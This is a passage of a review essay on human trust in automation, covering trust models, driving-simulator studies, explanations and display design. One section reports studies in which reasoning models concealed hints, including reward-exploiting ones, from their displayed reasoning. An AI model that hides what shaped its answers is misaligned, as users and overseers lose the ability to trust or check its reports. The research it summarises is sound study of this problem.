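where B is the operator's belief about the automation's capability, s is the weight given to that belief, and e is a random disturbance. A small s means strong inertia. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about her own capability, and her preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. If s is 0.2, B is 0.90 and there is no disturbance, the formula is the one that the two pump operators followed.

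The random term will sometimes push an operator's trust from slightly below his self-confidence to above it, so that he tries the automation and learns that it is good. Without some disturbance like this, the second pump operator would stay on manual control forever, which seems too rigid for real people.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that Gao and Lee's model reproduces the inertia of trust and the non-linear relationship between trust, self-confidence and reliance. These patterns were already known when Gao and Lee built the model, so reproducing them is weaker evidence for it than correctly predicting a new pattern would be.

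Raeth and Reising had earlier adapted the 1992 equation to combat pilots, adding a term for danger and a memory of many past trials. In their simulation of a mission with two failures, the inexperienced pilot lost more trust after each failure than the experienced one. But this result followed from their assumption that the inexperienced pilot gives recent events much more weight, and they had not yet tested the model with pilots.

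### A malfunction on the motorway

In 2019, researchers at Ulm University reported two experiments that tracked people's trust during a first drive in an automated car. In the first, 31 people rode in a motorway simulator, played Tetris while the car drove itself, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway and stopped safely at the side of the road. That group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh, the two groups' trust did not differ reliably.

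This is the pattern of an acute fault, and it also shows that inertia can be brief. But trust fell again after the car later issued its second takeover request, and it had not recovered by the final measurement.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of knowing about the fault in advance. Some drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they practised the emergency stop. Among drivers who then experienced a malfunction, average trust went from 5.75 to 5.67 with this information and fell from 5.60 to 5.13 without it. This agrees with Riley's finding about known faults. But these groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the analysis tested each group separately for a dip, so the experiment does not establish that the information made the dip smaller.

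The simulator also returned drivers to automated mode after the malfunction as part of the scenario, so they kept seeing evidence that the car worked whether or not they trusted it. The experiments therefore support the link from observation to trust, but could not show whether drivers would have turned the automation back on if they had been free to choose.

### Automation that improves

The loop's prediction about early failures is important because software often gets better after people start using it. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this prediction in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, using an online task in which participants judged whether a briefly shown image contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49, and an automated aid recommended an answer before each image. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose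 in steps from 50 to 100 per cent for 53 people and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for 45 others.

Trust declined in both groups, even among the people whose aid was improving and whose own accuracy rose with its reliability. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70 per cent to 100 per cent by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

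The obvious interpretation is that the first group's bad start kept them from learning that the aid had improved. The team's blog post, *Most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, suggests that people who write off a faulty aid stop checking it and so do not notice when it gets better. Two details make this less certain. Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, which suggests that they were still taking some of its advice. And the group whose trust later grew had started with less of it, since people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it less during the first block than people with the 50 per cent aid did.

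The experiment also complicates Lee and See's distinction between systems that people can observe without using them and systems that they cannot. Participants saw every recommendation, as with the target-marking aid, but nobody told them which were correct, and the images were too difficult to check with confidence. Seeing what a system does helps to correct trust only if the person can also tell whether it was right.

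### The link that experiments have left out

Inertia has good support, since Lee and Moray measured trial by trial and found it in both trust and reliance. Evidence for the complete loop, in which trust and reliance change each other, is much weaker. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out, most researchers measured trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment, which cannot show the loop. The Ulm drivers could not abandon the automation permanently, and Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly. Lee and Moray let operators choose freely between manual and automatic control, but described the operators' trust and reliance with separate equations.

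Researchers could test the loop directly by giving people a good controller and letting them decide whether to use it. While working by hand, half of them would see a display of what the controller would have done and whether it would have succeeded. If the loop works as Lee and See describe, people without the display should split into steady users and steady non-users, while most people with it should come to use the controller.

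Such an experiment might also need to run longer than usual. Renata and Lee note in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies which assume that trust in automation converges within a team typically last only hours or days. They modelled how trust spreads between team members to find out whether it converges or whether small disturbances send it towards different endpoints, which matters for crews on long deep-space missions.

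## Process-based trust when the system is an opaque learned model

Through the feedback between trust and reliance, people learn about a system only in the conditions they have met. Knowing how it works could help them predict its behaviour elsewhere, but such process-based trust requires algorithms that a person can understand and judge suitable for the task. A neural network's behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers set by training, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists a language model with 685 billion of them. An engineer can read the rules of a pump controller and decide whether they suit the job, but nobody can do this with a neural network's parameters.

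Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that the opacity of learned models is a more severe form of an old problem. If a neural network runs the heating, the household may not know when or why a heater will come on, but people have had that problem with automation for decades. The argument is fair for users but less so for engineers, who can no longer look up when or why the system will turn a heater on.

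People can form process-based trust in a system even when it is opaque. Lucas and colleagues define this trust as the belief that a machine has the right "recipe", so a person can have it without any evidence.

### Simpler automation that people can judge

In 2004, Lee and See anticipated part of the problem by distinguishing trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, whose capability people can judge correctly. High performance sometimes requires complex algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, so making automation more trustworthy can make it less trustable. They suggested that "simpler but less capable" automation may sometimes be better, because results also depend on whether people use it appropriately. They left open when simpler automation would be better and how far training and interface design could reduce the conflict.

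Some invented figures show when their suggestion would hold. Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. A simple rule based on payslips correctly predicts whether applicants will repay in 95 per cent of salaried cases and 50 per cent of self-employed cases, or 72.5 per cent overall. A learned model is right for 82 per cent of all applicants, but the loan officer can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Working alone, she is right for 75 per cent of each group.

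She can see why a rule about payslips fails for the self-employed, so she uses it for salaried applicants, judges the others herself and gets 85 per cent right. With the learned model, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gets 82 per cent right, so she does better with the less capable system.

This advantage disappears if the learned model's accuracy rises above 85 per cent, so the case for simpler automation weakens as learned models improve. The officer also didn't need to understand the payslip rule. She could have learned the same thing from a record of its past results for each group, and the bank could compile such a record for the learned model too. Understanding is most useful where no record exists. If the bank starts lending to students, she can see that the payslip rule will not work for them, but she cannot predict how the learned model will behave.

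Experiments suggest that people do not automatically benefit from seeing an algorithm, even a simple one. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor (2006) asked people to manage a simulated city with advice from an automated aid. Showing them the aid's algorithm, as text or as a diagram, affected their reported trust and their performance. This supports Lee and See's claim that process information influences trust, though such information does not necessarily make trust match the aid's capabilities more closely.

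In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features and whose weights were either shown or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but the researchers did not find that they followed it more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, apparently because there was too much information to take in. The loan officer's gain therefore depends on her spotting the payslip rule's weakness, and showing her the full rule might make that harder.

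### Four things that "process" can mean

When a system is too complex to display in full, people who ask how it works may get several kinds of answer. The table lists these for a bank that uses a learned model.

| Meaning of "process" | Example at the bank | What the loan officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The computation itself | The arithmetic that turns an application into a prediction | Almost nothing |
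| An explanation produced for the user | A statement that low income counted against the applicant | Whether it is plausible and matches the application |
| Displayed reasoning | Text that a language model generates before its answer | Whether the steps are valid, but not whether they led to the answer |
| Training and testing | The past loans the developer used, and its test results | Whatever the developer or an auditor publishes |

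Knowing the system's computation would give the most reliable basis for predicting its performance, since the computation determines what the system does in every situation. Specialists can trace parts of it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic's researchers traced parts of the computation in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model had been given an answer and produced a plausible chain of reasoning to support it. This was visible in their diagram of the computation but not in the model's text.

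A loan officer could not do such an analysis, so she would have to trust the specialists and their tools. The tools are still limited. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of language models' behaviour and found that interpretability tools provided no benefit, including on a small model with its reasoning switched on.

### Explanations written for the user

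An explanation gives people something they can read in place of the computation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

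Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for the same effect with language models. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers split them into five groups of 25.

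| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and the full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The one-sided explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as expected from Bansal's result. The two-sided explanation was the most promising, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points, and the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be chance.

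DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered. It had no access to how R1 had reached its answers, so these explanations could contain no information about R1's process. Yet in 83.0 per cent of responses to the one-sided explanations, participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own reasoning text. Feeling that one understands a process is evidently a poor guide to whether one has learned anything about it.

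Sources have done better than explanations at fostering appropriate reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the same research, explanations increased reliance on both, although inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. A link to a bank's published lending rules lets the officer check a model's answer only if the link works and the source is sound. Checking gives her information about the model's performance, but not about how it reached the answer.

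*LLM4Trust* (2026), which uses language models to assess how far to trust other parties, reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions with and without the models' explanations. Accuracy rose by 28.97 per cent and confidence by 24.73 per cent when they had the explanations. But if the explanations were mostly right, volunteers could have improved just by following them, so the result does not show that their trust became better calibrated.

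### Whether displayed reasoning reports what shaped the answer

Many language models now generate a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks much more like the process itself than an explanation written afterwards would. Researchers call the passage faithful if its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer, a definition that *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) takes from earlier work.

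Since nobody can observe those mechanisms directly, in most tests the experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful passage should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a further test, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

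Young extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to another model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained very little of the variation. Acknowledgement was least common (35.5 per cent) when the hint was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and most common (79.4 per cent) when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

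These rates depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For hints that cited a Stanford professor's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from the judge. The key-phrase method counts any mention of the professor, even if the passage does not admit that the opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader criterion may explain the gap. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

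By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss it. Young interprets this difference as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to list influences. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning, so even a diligent reader may not see the passage that these tests examine.

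An incomplete report can still be useful. Suppose a hint influences 20 per cent of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If the officer sees the hint mentioned, she knows it mattered. If she doesn't, the chance that it mattered anyway is

0.2 × (1 − f) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − f) + 0.8],

where f is the rate of acknowledgement. At the highest rate Young found, this is about 2.5 per cent, so silence is reassuring. At the lowest it is 13 per cent, not much below the 20 per cent she started with. The calculation covers only influences that she already suspects.

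Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. A model asked whether X is greater than Y, and then whether Y is greater than X, may answer yes both times and give reasons for each. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in the written steps, correct it without mentioning it, and still reach the right answer, so a reader who checks those steps carefully would reject a correct answer.

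Displayed reasoning seems more dependable on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't perform well without it, but can otherwise be "performative", continuing long after the answer has settled. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise argues that task difficulty affects whether the reasoning influences the answer. This is partly good for users, who want the most help with hard problems, but those are also the problems on which they are least able to tell whether the steps are valid.

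Even completely faithful reasoning would not show that an answer is correct, since a model can faithfully report a bad method. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between faithfulness and correctness across models and question sets. It did find that models were more uncertain about answers that were less faithful to the reasoning, with correlations from 0.330 to 0.796. This uncertainty could help developers identify doubtful answers, but users cannot see it by reading the text.

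### What people do with visible reasoning and plans

Palod and colleagues' figures for the full reasoning text do not support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The full text raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4 to 75.0 per cent and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 54.0 per cent against 54.2. People who saw it judged correctly 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides, while people who saw only the answer did so 53.8 per cent of the time.

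Participants who found the reasoning text helpful accepted more of the answers but were worse at judging them. They accepted 86.7 per cent and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, whereas those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. The text may have been confusing more often when the answer was wrong, in which case confusion was a useful warning. A company that edited its models' reasoning to read more smoothly could remove that warning without making any answer more accurate.

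The format of the reasoning affects whether people can find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same problems in six formats and inserted one error into some of the passages. More participants preferred a format that set out a plan and then carried it out (26 per cent) than plain step-by-step text (22 per cent). But participants located the error in 95.5 per cent of the faulty step-by-step passages and only 57.1 per cent of the faulty plans. They also reported errors in 19.2 per cent of the correct plans and 7.7 per cent of the correct step-by-step passages.

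Each person judged one passage per format for errors, so the difference in false alarms reflects only a few people's judgments. The gap in finding real errors is larger and more convincing. However, Lim and colleagues used only problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, and they added the errors themselves. The experiment therefore measures how well people proofread reasoning, which is only part of knowing when to distrust an answer.

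Plans matter more when an AI system acts on them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. Users could take part in the planning, the execution or both, depending on their group. In Lee and See's terms, the plan gives users process information before there is any performance to judge, and it describes steps the assistant will take.

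Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and fix errors in execution, and it could improve the results, but it did not calibrate their trust. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Taking part also increased mental effort and reduced people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. A visible plan can evidently help people correct mistakes even if it is a poor guide to how much to trust the assistant.

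### When past performance stops being a guide

These experiments give designers good reason to doubt that more process information will help people match their trust to the system's capabilities. It often makes people more willing to accept an answer, and how much they like an explanation is a poor guide to its quality. If the loan officer has an accurate record of the model's results for each type of applicant, she may do better to use that and ignore the explanations.

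A loan officer's record of a model's past results becomes unreliable when conditions change. Two models might each have been right for 90 per cent of applicants during ten years of economic growth, although one gives most weight to an applicant's debts and the other to how long the applicant has kept the same job. When a recession closes large employers, the second model may approve people who are about to lose a job they have held for twenty years. An officer who knows only the models' past performance has to extrapolate from it, so she will trust both equally. If she also knows what each model relies on, she can foresee the second model's mistakes before any borrowers default.

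Lee and See make the related point that appropriate trust depends on understanding how context affects the automation's capability. The Ulm drivers who learned that large white surfaces could confuse the sensors had this sort of knowledge, and they could apply it on roads they had never driven.

Most experiments on explanations and displayed reasoning test whether people can judge one answer at a time, with the model and the type of question held constant. In those conditions, a record of performance is most useful and process information can add little. A fairer test would let people learn about a system in one set of conditions, with or without an account of what it relies on, and then change the conditions without warning. If the account were accurate, people who had it should reduce their trust sooner. If the account made no difference even then, there would be little reason left to provide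 it.

### Trust in testing, audits and the developer

A description of the training data is the information most likely to warn the officer about a recession, and also the easiest to publish. If it shows that the developer trained the model only on loans from years of growth, she can infer, without access to the parameters, that the model has had no chance to learn how borrowers behave in a slump. Counting this description as process information stretches Lee and See's definition, because it covers how the algorithms came to exist rather than how they work. Test results fit the definition even less well. A report that the model was right for 90 per cent of applicants describes performance, even though someone other than the officer observed it.

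An audit is harder to classify. Process is a kind of information and judgement by category is a way of taking information in, so an officer who trusts a model because an auditor approved it may be relying on both. One officer may read the audit, notice that it covered only salaried applicants, and work out where the model is likely to fail. A colleague may check the same document only for the auditor's stamp and class the model as an approved product, without learning where it is likely to fail.

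The colleague's approach can still be sensible. An auditor may have access to data, tests and staff that no loan officer could get, so her stamp may be based on much better evidence than he would get from reading an explanation himself. Liao and Sundar describe similar proposals, including independent certification, and the view that the public distrusts AI because the regulation that would guarantee its trustworthiness is underdeveloped. On that view, documents that outsiders can audit matter even if most people never read them.

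Relying on the stamp of approval has two drawbacks. It moves much of the trust from the model to the auditor or developer. Like other trust based on category, it is also fragile in abnormal conditions, when process information should help most. For example, a stamp earned during years of economic growth doesn't show whether the model will still work in a recession.

Liao and Sundar also describe a test, from Jacovi and colleagues, that applies to stamps of approval as well as to explanations. Trust is warranted if it depends causally on the model's trustworthiness, so an experimenter can check by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. An audit repeated after every update could pass this test, because a worse model would lose its approval. If the auditor examines the model only once and the developer keeps changing it, the officer's colleague will trust the tenth version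 as much as the first.

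## Design guidance for trustable automation

Lee and See end their review with sixteen recommendations about displays, evaluation, training and the organisation around the user. They derive the recommendations from their model and call them tentative. They give no thresholds, such as how reliable a system must be before a designer can leave out a warning.

### Appropriate trust instead of greater trust

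The first recommendation, which guides the rest, is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Design errors, poor maintenance and unforeseen conditions make completely reliable automation impossible, so users of any system should trust it less in some situations.

Ben, the coastguard officer, works by hand in fog, when his trust in the software falls below 0.70. This lets him identify 82.5 per cent of ships overall. Suppose the manufacturer adds a warm, assured voice that raises his trust in fog to 0.75. He then uses the software in fog, where it succeeds only 55 per cent of the time, and his overall success rate falls to 75 per cent. A survey would show increased trust, which the manufacturer might count as a success.

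### Making automation trustable

The rest of Lee and See's first group of recommendations concerns how well users can judge the automation. Designers can help by simplifying the algorithms, which may make the automation less capable, or by showing more clearly what the algorithms do.

Showing past performance would give an operator who never switches the automation on some evidence of how well it works. The format of the record matters too. Lee and See cite research in which people assessed risks differently when they saw frequency counts, such as 3 failures in 200 jobs, instead of percentages without context.

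Designers should also show intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. On the Royal Majesty, for example, a label such as "estimated position, no satellite signal" across the map on the main console would have shown the officers that the process had changed.

Lee and See want designers to describe a system's purpose and range of use in terms of the user's goals. For example, telling a driver that the cruise control will not stop for a queue is more useful than saying it is "designed for motorways". Training should cover the system's expected reliability, its mechanisms and its intended use. In one study they cite, pilots used a display that predicted the movements of other aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were not fully reliable helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

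The last recommendation in this group is to evaluate human-like features carefully, especially speech. Speech can give people false expectations of what a machine can do. In one experiment, people trusted a system more when it used synthetic speech throughout than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. People may also comply with a spoken command when they would not act on a message that only informed them. Lee and See suggest that designers might adjust how synthetic a voice sounds to calibrate trust.

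### Relating capability to the situation

A record of past performance is of limited use if it is only an average. In their second group of recommendations, Lee and See therefore ask designers to show how performance has depended on the situation and to help the operator recognise the current situation. These recommendations are meant to improve the resolution and specificity of trust. Ann, the officer who trusted the coastguard software equally in all weather, needed separate success rates for clear weather and fog. Lee and See also cite work by Masalonis in which training made air traffic controllers' trust in their decision aids more appropriate when the aids' reliability varied with the situation.

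A display can convey how reliable a source of information is without words. In 1996, Montgomery and Sorkin gave people a detection task with several sources of information and varied the brightness of each source according to its reliability. Participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

In the same group of guidelines, Lee and See suggest giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. They also ask evaluators to measure the calibration, resolution and specificity of trust.

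Lee and See acknowledge that little research had examined how to keep trust appropriate as conditions change. They point to ecological interface design, which displays the physical and other constraints on whatever the operator controls. They knew of no research on how to connect such a display to the automation's capabilities.

### Organisations and teams

The recommendations about culture, organisations and teams have the least evidence behind them, and much of it comes from research on trust between people. Training has to take account of gossip about the automation, and Lee and See also mention retraining. For example, after a software update fixes a fault, staff who have never used the new version may keep repeating stories about the fault.

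Lee and See also advise evaluators to consider cultural and individual differences. They cite a comparison of online services in Finland, Sweden and Iceland. Customers in all three countries trusted a simple design, but the Finns were the most wary of a complex one and the Icelanders the most trusting. A company that tested its complex design only in Iceland would overestimate how readily Finns would trust it.

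Teams also face the problem of what Lee and See call meta trust, which is one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. Suppose two operators run a plant on alternate shifts. Each has to judge how far to trust the pump controller and whether the other will take over by hand when it fails. The guidance does not cover how to help them, although a log of when and why each operator overrode the controller would be a start.

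### A worked design for adaptive cruise control

Applied to adaptive cruise control, the guidance might produce the design below. The numbers are invented.

| Basis | What to show | When | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How often the system kept a safe gap without help: 497 of 500 slowdowns on dry motorways, 41 of 50 in heavy rain | Before a journey, and when the weather changes | Assuming that a good record in dry weather also applies in rain |
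| Process | The gap, the closing speed and the hardest braking the system can apply, with a clear sign if the radar loses the car ahead | Continuously while driving | Waiting for the car to brake harder than it can, or missing a sensor failure |
| Purpose | "For moving traffic on motorways. Does not stop for stationary vehicles." | When the driver first gets the car, and whenever she leaves a motorway | Expecting the car to stop for a queue |

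When to show each kind of information depends on how quickly it changes. The closing speed can change within a second, so the driver needs to see it all the time. The intended use stays the same, and the driver would soon stop noticing a permanent reminder of it.

Many drivers lack the information in the purpose row. In a study published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, only two participants understood that the adaptive cruise control in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Drivers' trust nevertheless increased with experience, as one would expect if they seldom met a stationary queue and the system otherwise worked well. Misunderstanding this limit can be dangerous. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) cites an experiment by Nilsson in which drivers approaching a stopped queue failed to intervene because they believed the cruise control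 could deal with it.

### Showing drivers the limits

Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design to build a display much like the one in the process row. A yellow shape on a small dashboard screen represented the driver's car's relationship to the car ahead. It moved down the screen as the gap shortened, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and widened as the closing speed increased. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit, about a third of the car's full braking power. The yellow faded towards grey in rain, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead.

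Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, half of them with the display. Each could switch adaptive cruise control on or off at will during two 20-minute drives. On one drive, heavy traffic made the car ahead brake harder than the cruise control could. On the other, rain made the radar cut out. Each drive had 44 points at which the cruise control would fail if it was on.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often in response to failures and reacted about equally fast however large the failure was. Drivers without it reacted more slowly to larger failures and had five collisions, while drivers with the display had none. Seppelt and Lee report the difference in collisions as statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If the display made no difference, five independent collisions would all fall in the same group one time in 16. The collisions may also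 not have been independent, since one driver could have had several.

When the cruise control was working properly, drivers had it on for about two-thirds of the time, and the display did not measurably change this. This fits the principle of appropriate trust, because the display mainly affected what drivers did when the automation failed. However, Seppelt and Lee measured reliance rather than trust, so it is unclear whether the display changed drivers' attitudes or only helped them notice danger.

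The display had no measurable benefit in rain when the cruise control failed. Drivers tended not to use the cruise control in rain, so they encountered few sensor failures, and the two groups together braked only 46 times in response. Seppelt and Lee also think that the fading colour hid the more important sign, the frozen shape, so two cues to the same problem can apparently interfere with each other.

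They suggest that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them. The experiment did not test this, because it compared the display only with no display, and no group received warnings.

### Confidence displays

Some systems can estimate how likely they are to be right at a given moment, which is more specific than a record of past results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such estimates with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

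Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This kind of display suits an opaque model because the pilot doesn't need to know how the network reached its answer. But it works only if the network's confidence is well calibrated. If the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence for a kind of icing absent from its training data, the display will encourage the pilot to follow bad advice.

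Fixed information about an aid's reliability can also affect trust and reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid that helped people identify targets in combat. People who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

Fröhlich and colleagues studied reliability indicators in a less urgent setting. Ten experts in digital tools for construction tried two versions of a system that made predictions about a renovation project. Reliability indicators made them more willing to take preliminary decisions, and they adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability shown. They also considered the system more useful and more reliable when it had the indicators, which could be a problem because labelling some predictions as doubtful does not make a system more reliable. The experts may have rated it higher because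 it disclosed which predictions were doubtful. With only ten participants, the study is more useful for suggesting designs than for measuring effects.

The experts wanted access to all the underlying information. Fröhlich and colleagues recommend showing reliability at several levels of detail, starting with something as simple as a traffic light, and explaining the reasons for it. Earlier interviews in the same field identified nine things that help people judge such data, including who supplied an estimate and how old it was. Project managers also considered an estimate more reliable if a contractual penalty applied. In Lee and See's terms, a penalty is closer to purpose than to performance, because it affects the supplier's motives.

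Research on reliability indicators has produced mixed results. Among the studies that Fröhlich and colleagues summarise, people did better on a memory task when the memory aid displayed its uncertainty. Confidence cues did not help people detect objects by sonar. In a test of software that filled in forms on mobile devices, users with reliability indicators took slightly longer and made more errors.

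### Transparent agents and trust cues

The US Army Research Laboratory developed a broader scheme for robots and other autonomous agents. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) combined performance, process and purpose with a theory of situation awareness. Their model has three levels of information. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considers, and level 3 is the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. A supply robot might display its route at level 1, the flooded track it is avoiding at level 2, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving before dark at level 3.

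Chen and colleagues illustrate purpose with an unmanned vehicle's current task, such as looking for threats along a route, rather than the use its designers intended. An operator can know what task a vehicle is doing without knowing whether it was designed for that task.

Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because revealing more about an unreliable agent should lower trust in it. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises later simulation experiments with a robotic squad member and a planning aid for several unmanned vehicles. As the agents became more transparent, operators performed better and considered them more trustworthy. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) reviewed experiments with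 the model and concluded that it supports proper calibration of trust.

The improvement in performance supports the conclusion that transparency calibrates trust. The increase in perceived trustworthiness is weaker evidence, because a merely persuasive display would also increase it. A stricter test would compare two equally bad agents, one transparent and one not. If the conclusion is right, people should trust the transparent agent less.

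de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, provide a more detailed catalogue for designers. They list the kinds of information that can influence a judgement of trust, and propose visual cues that show how risky or uncertain the system's information is. They apply the method to a scenario in which automation manages missions for several unmanned vehicles, with cues for five levels of evidence. The scenario shows what such cues could look like, but experiments would have to establish whether they improve trust.

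### The cost in time and attention

Every addition to a display takes time to read. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres during a two-second look at the dashboard. Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to increase with the amount of information. They suggest that the system should calculate the chance of success for the operator, and that a single integrated picture may reduce the workload further. They add that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

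Seppelt and Lee's experiment suggests that a good display can save more effort than it takes to use. While driving, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar, but could more easily be due to chance. The display's moving shape may have made it easier to judge the gap to the car ahead. However, the questions were spoken, so drivers did not have to divide their gaze between the questions and the display.

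Designers can also reduce the burden on users by showing information only when they need it. Fröhlich and colleagues cite evidence from Okamura and Yamada that cues may work better when they appear only after the system detects a problem with the user's trust. But the system has to infer trust from behaviour, and someone who works by hand may want the practice rather than distrust the automation. People also get few chances to learn what occasional displays mean. Seppelt and Lee argue that a continuous display lets drivers see how the automation behaves in many situations, including safe ones, and so form accurate expectations before anything goes wrong.

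### Surfaces that persuade

A display can increase trust without giving the user any information about what the automation can do. Lee and See report an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so.

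More realistic images led people to trust and rely more on an automated system that marked possible targets. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures.

Even a plain display has some realism and polish, so designers cannot avoid this problem by removing decoration. They could instead match the display's appearance to the reliability of its information, for example by blurring a doubtful image. The faded shape in the driving experiment shows that this can fail if it hides a more important cue.

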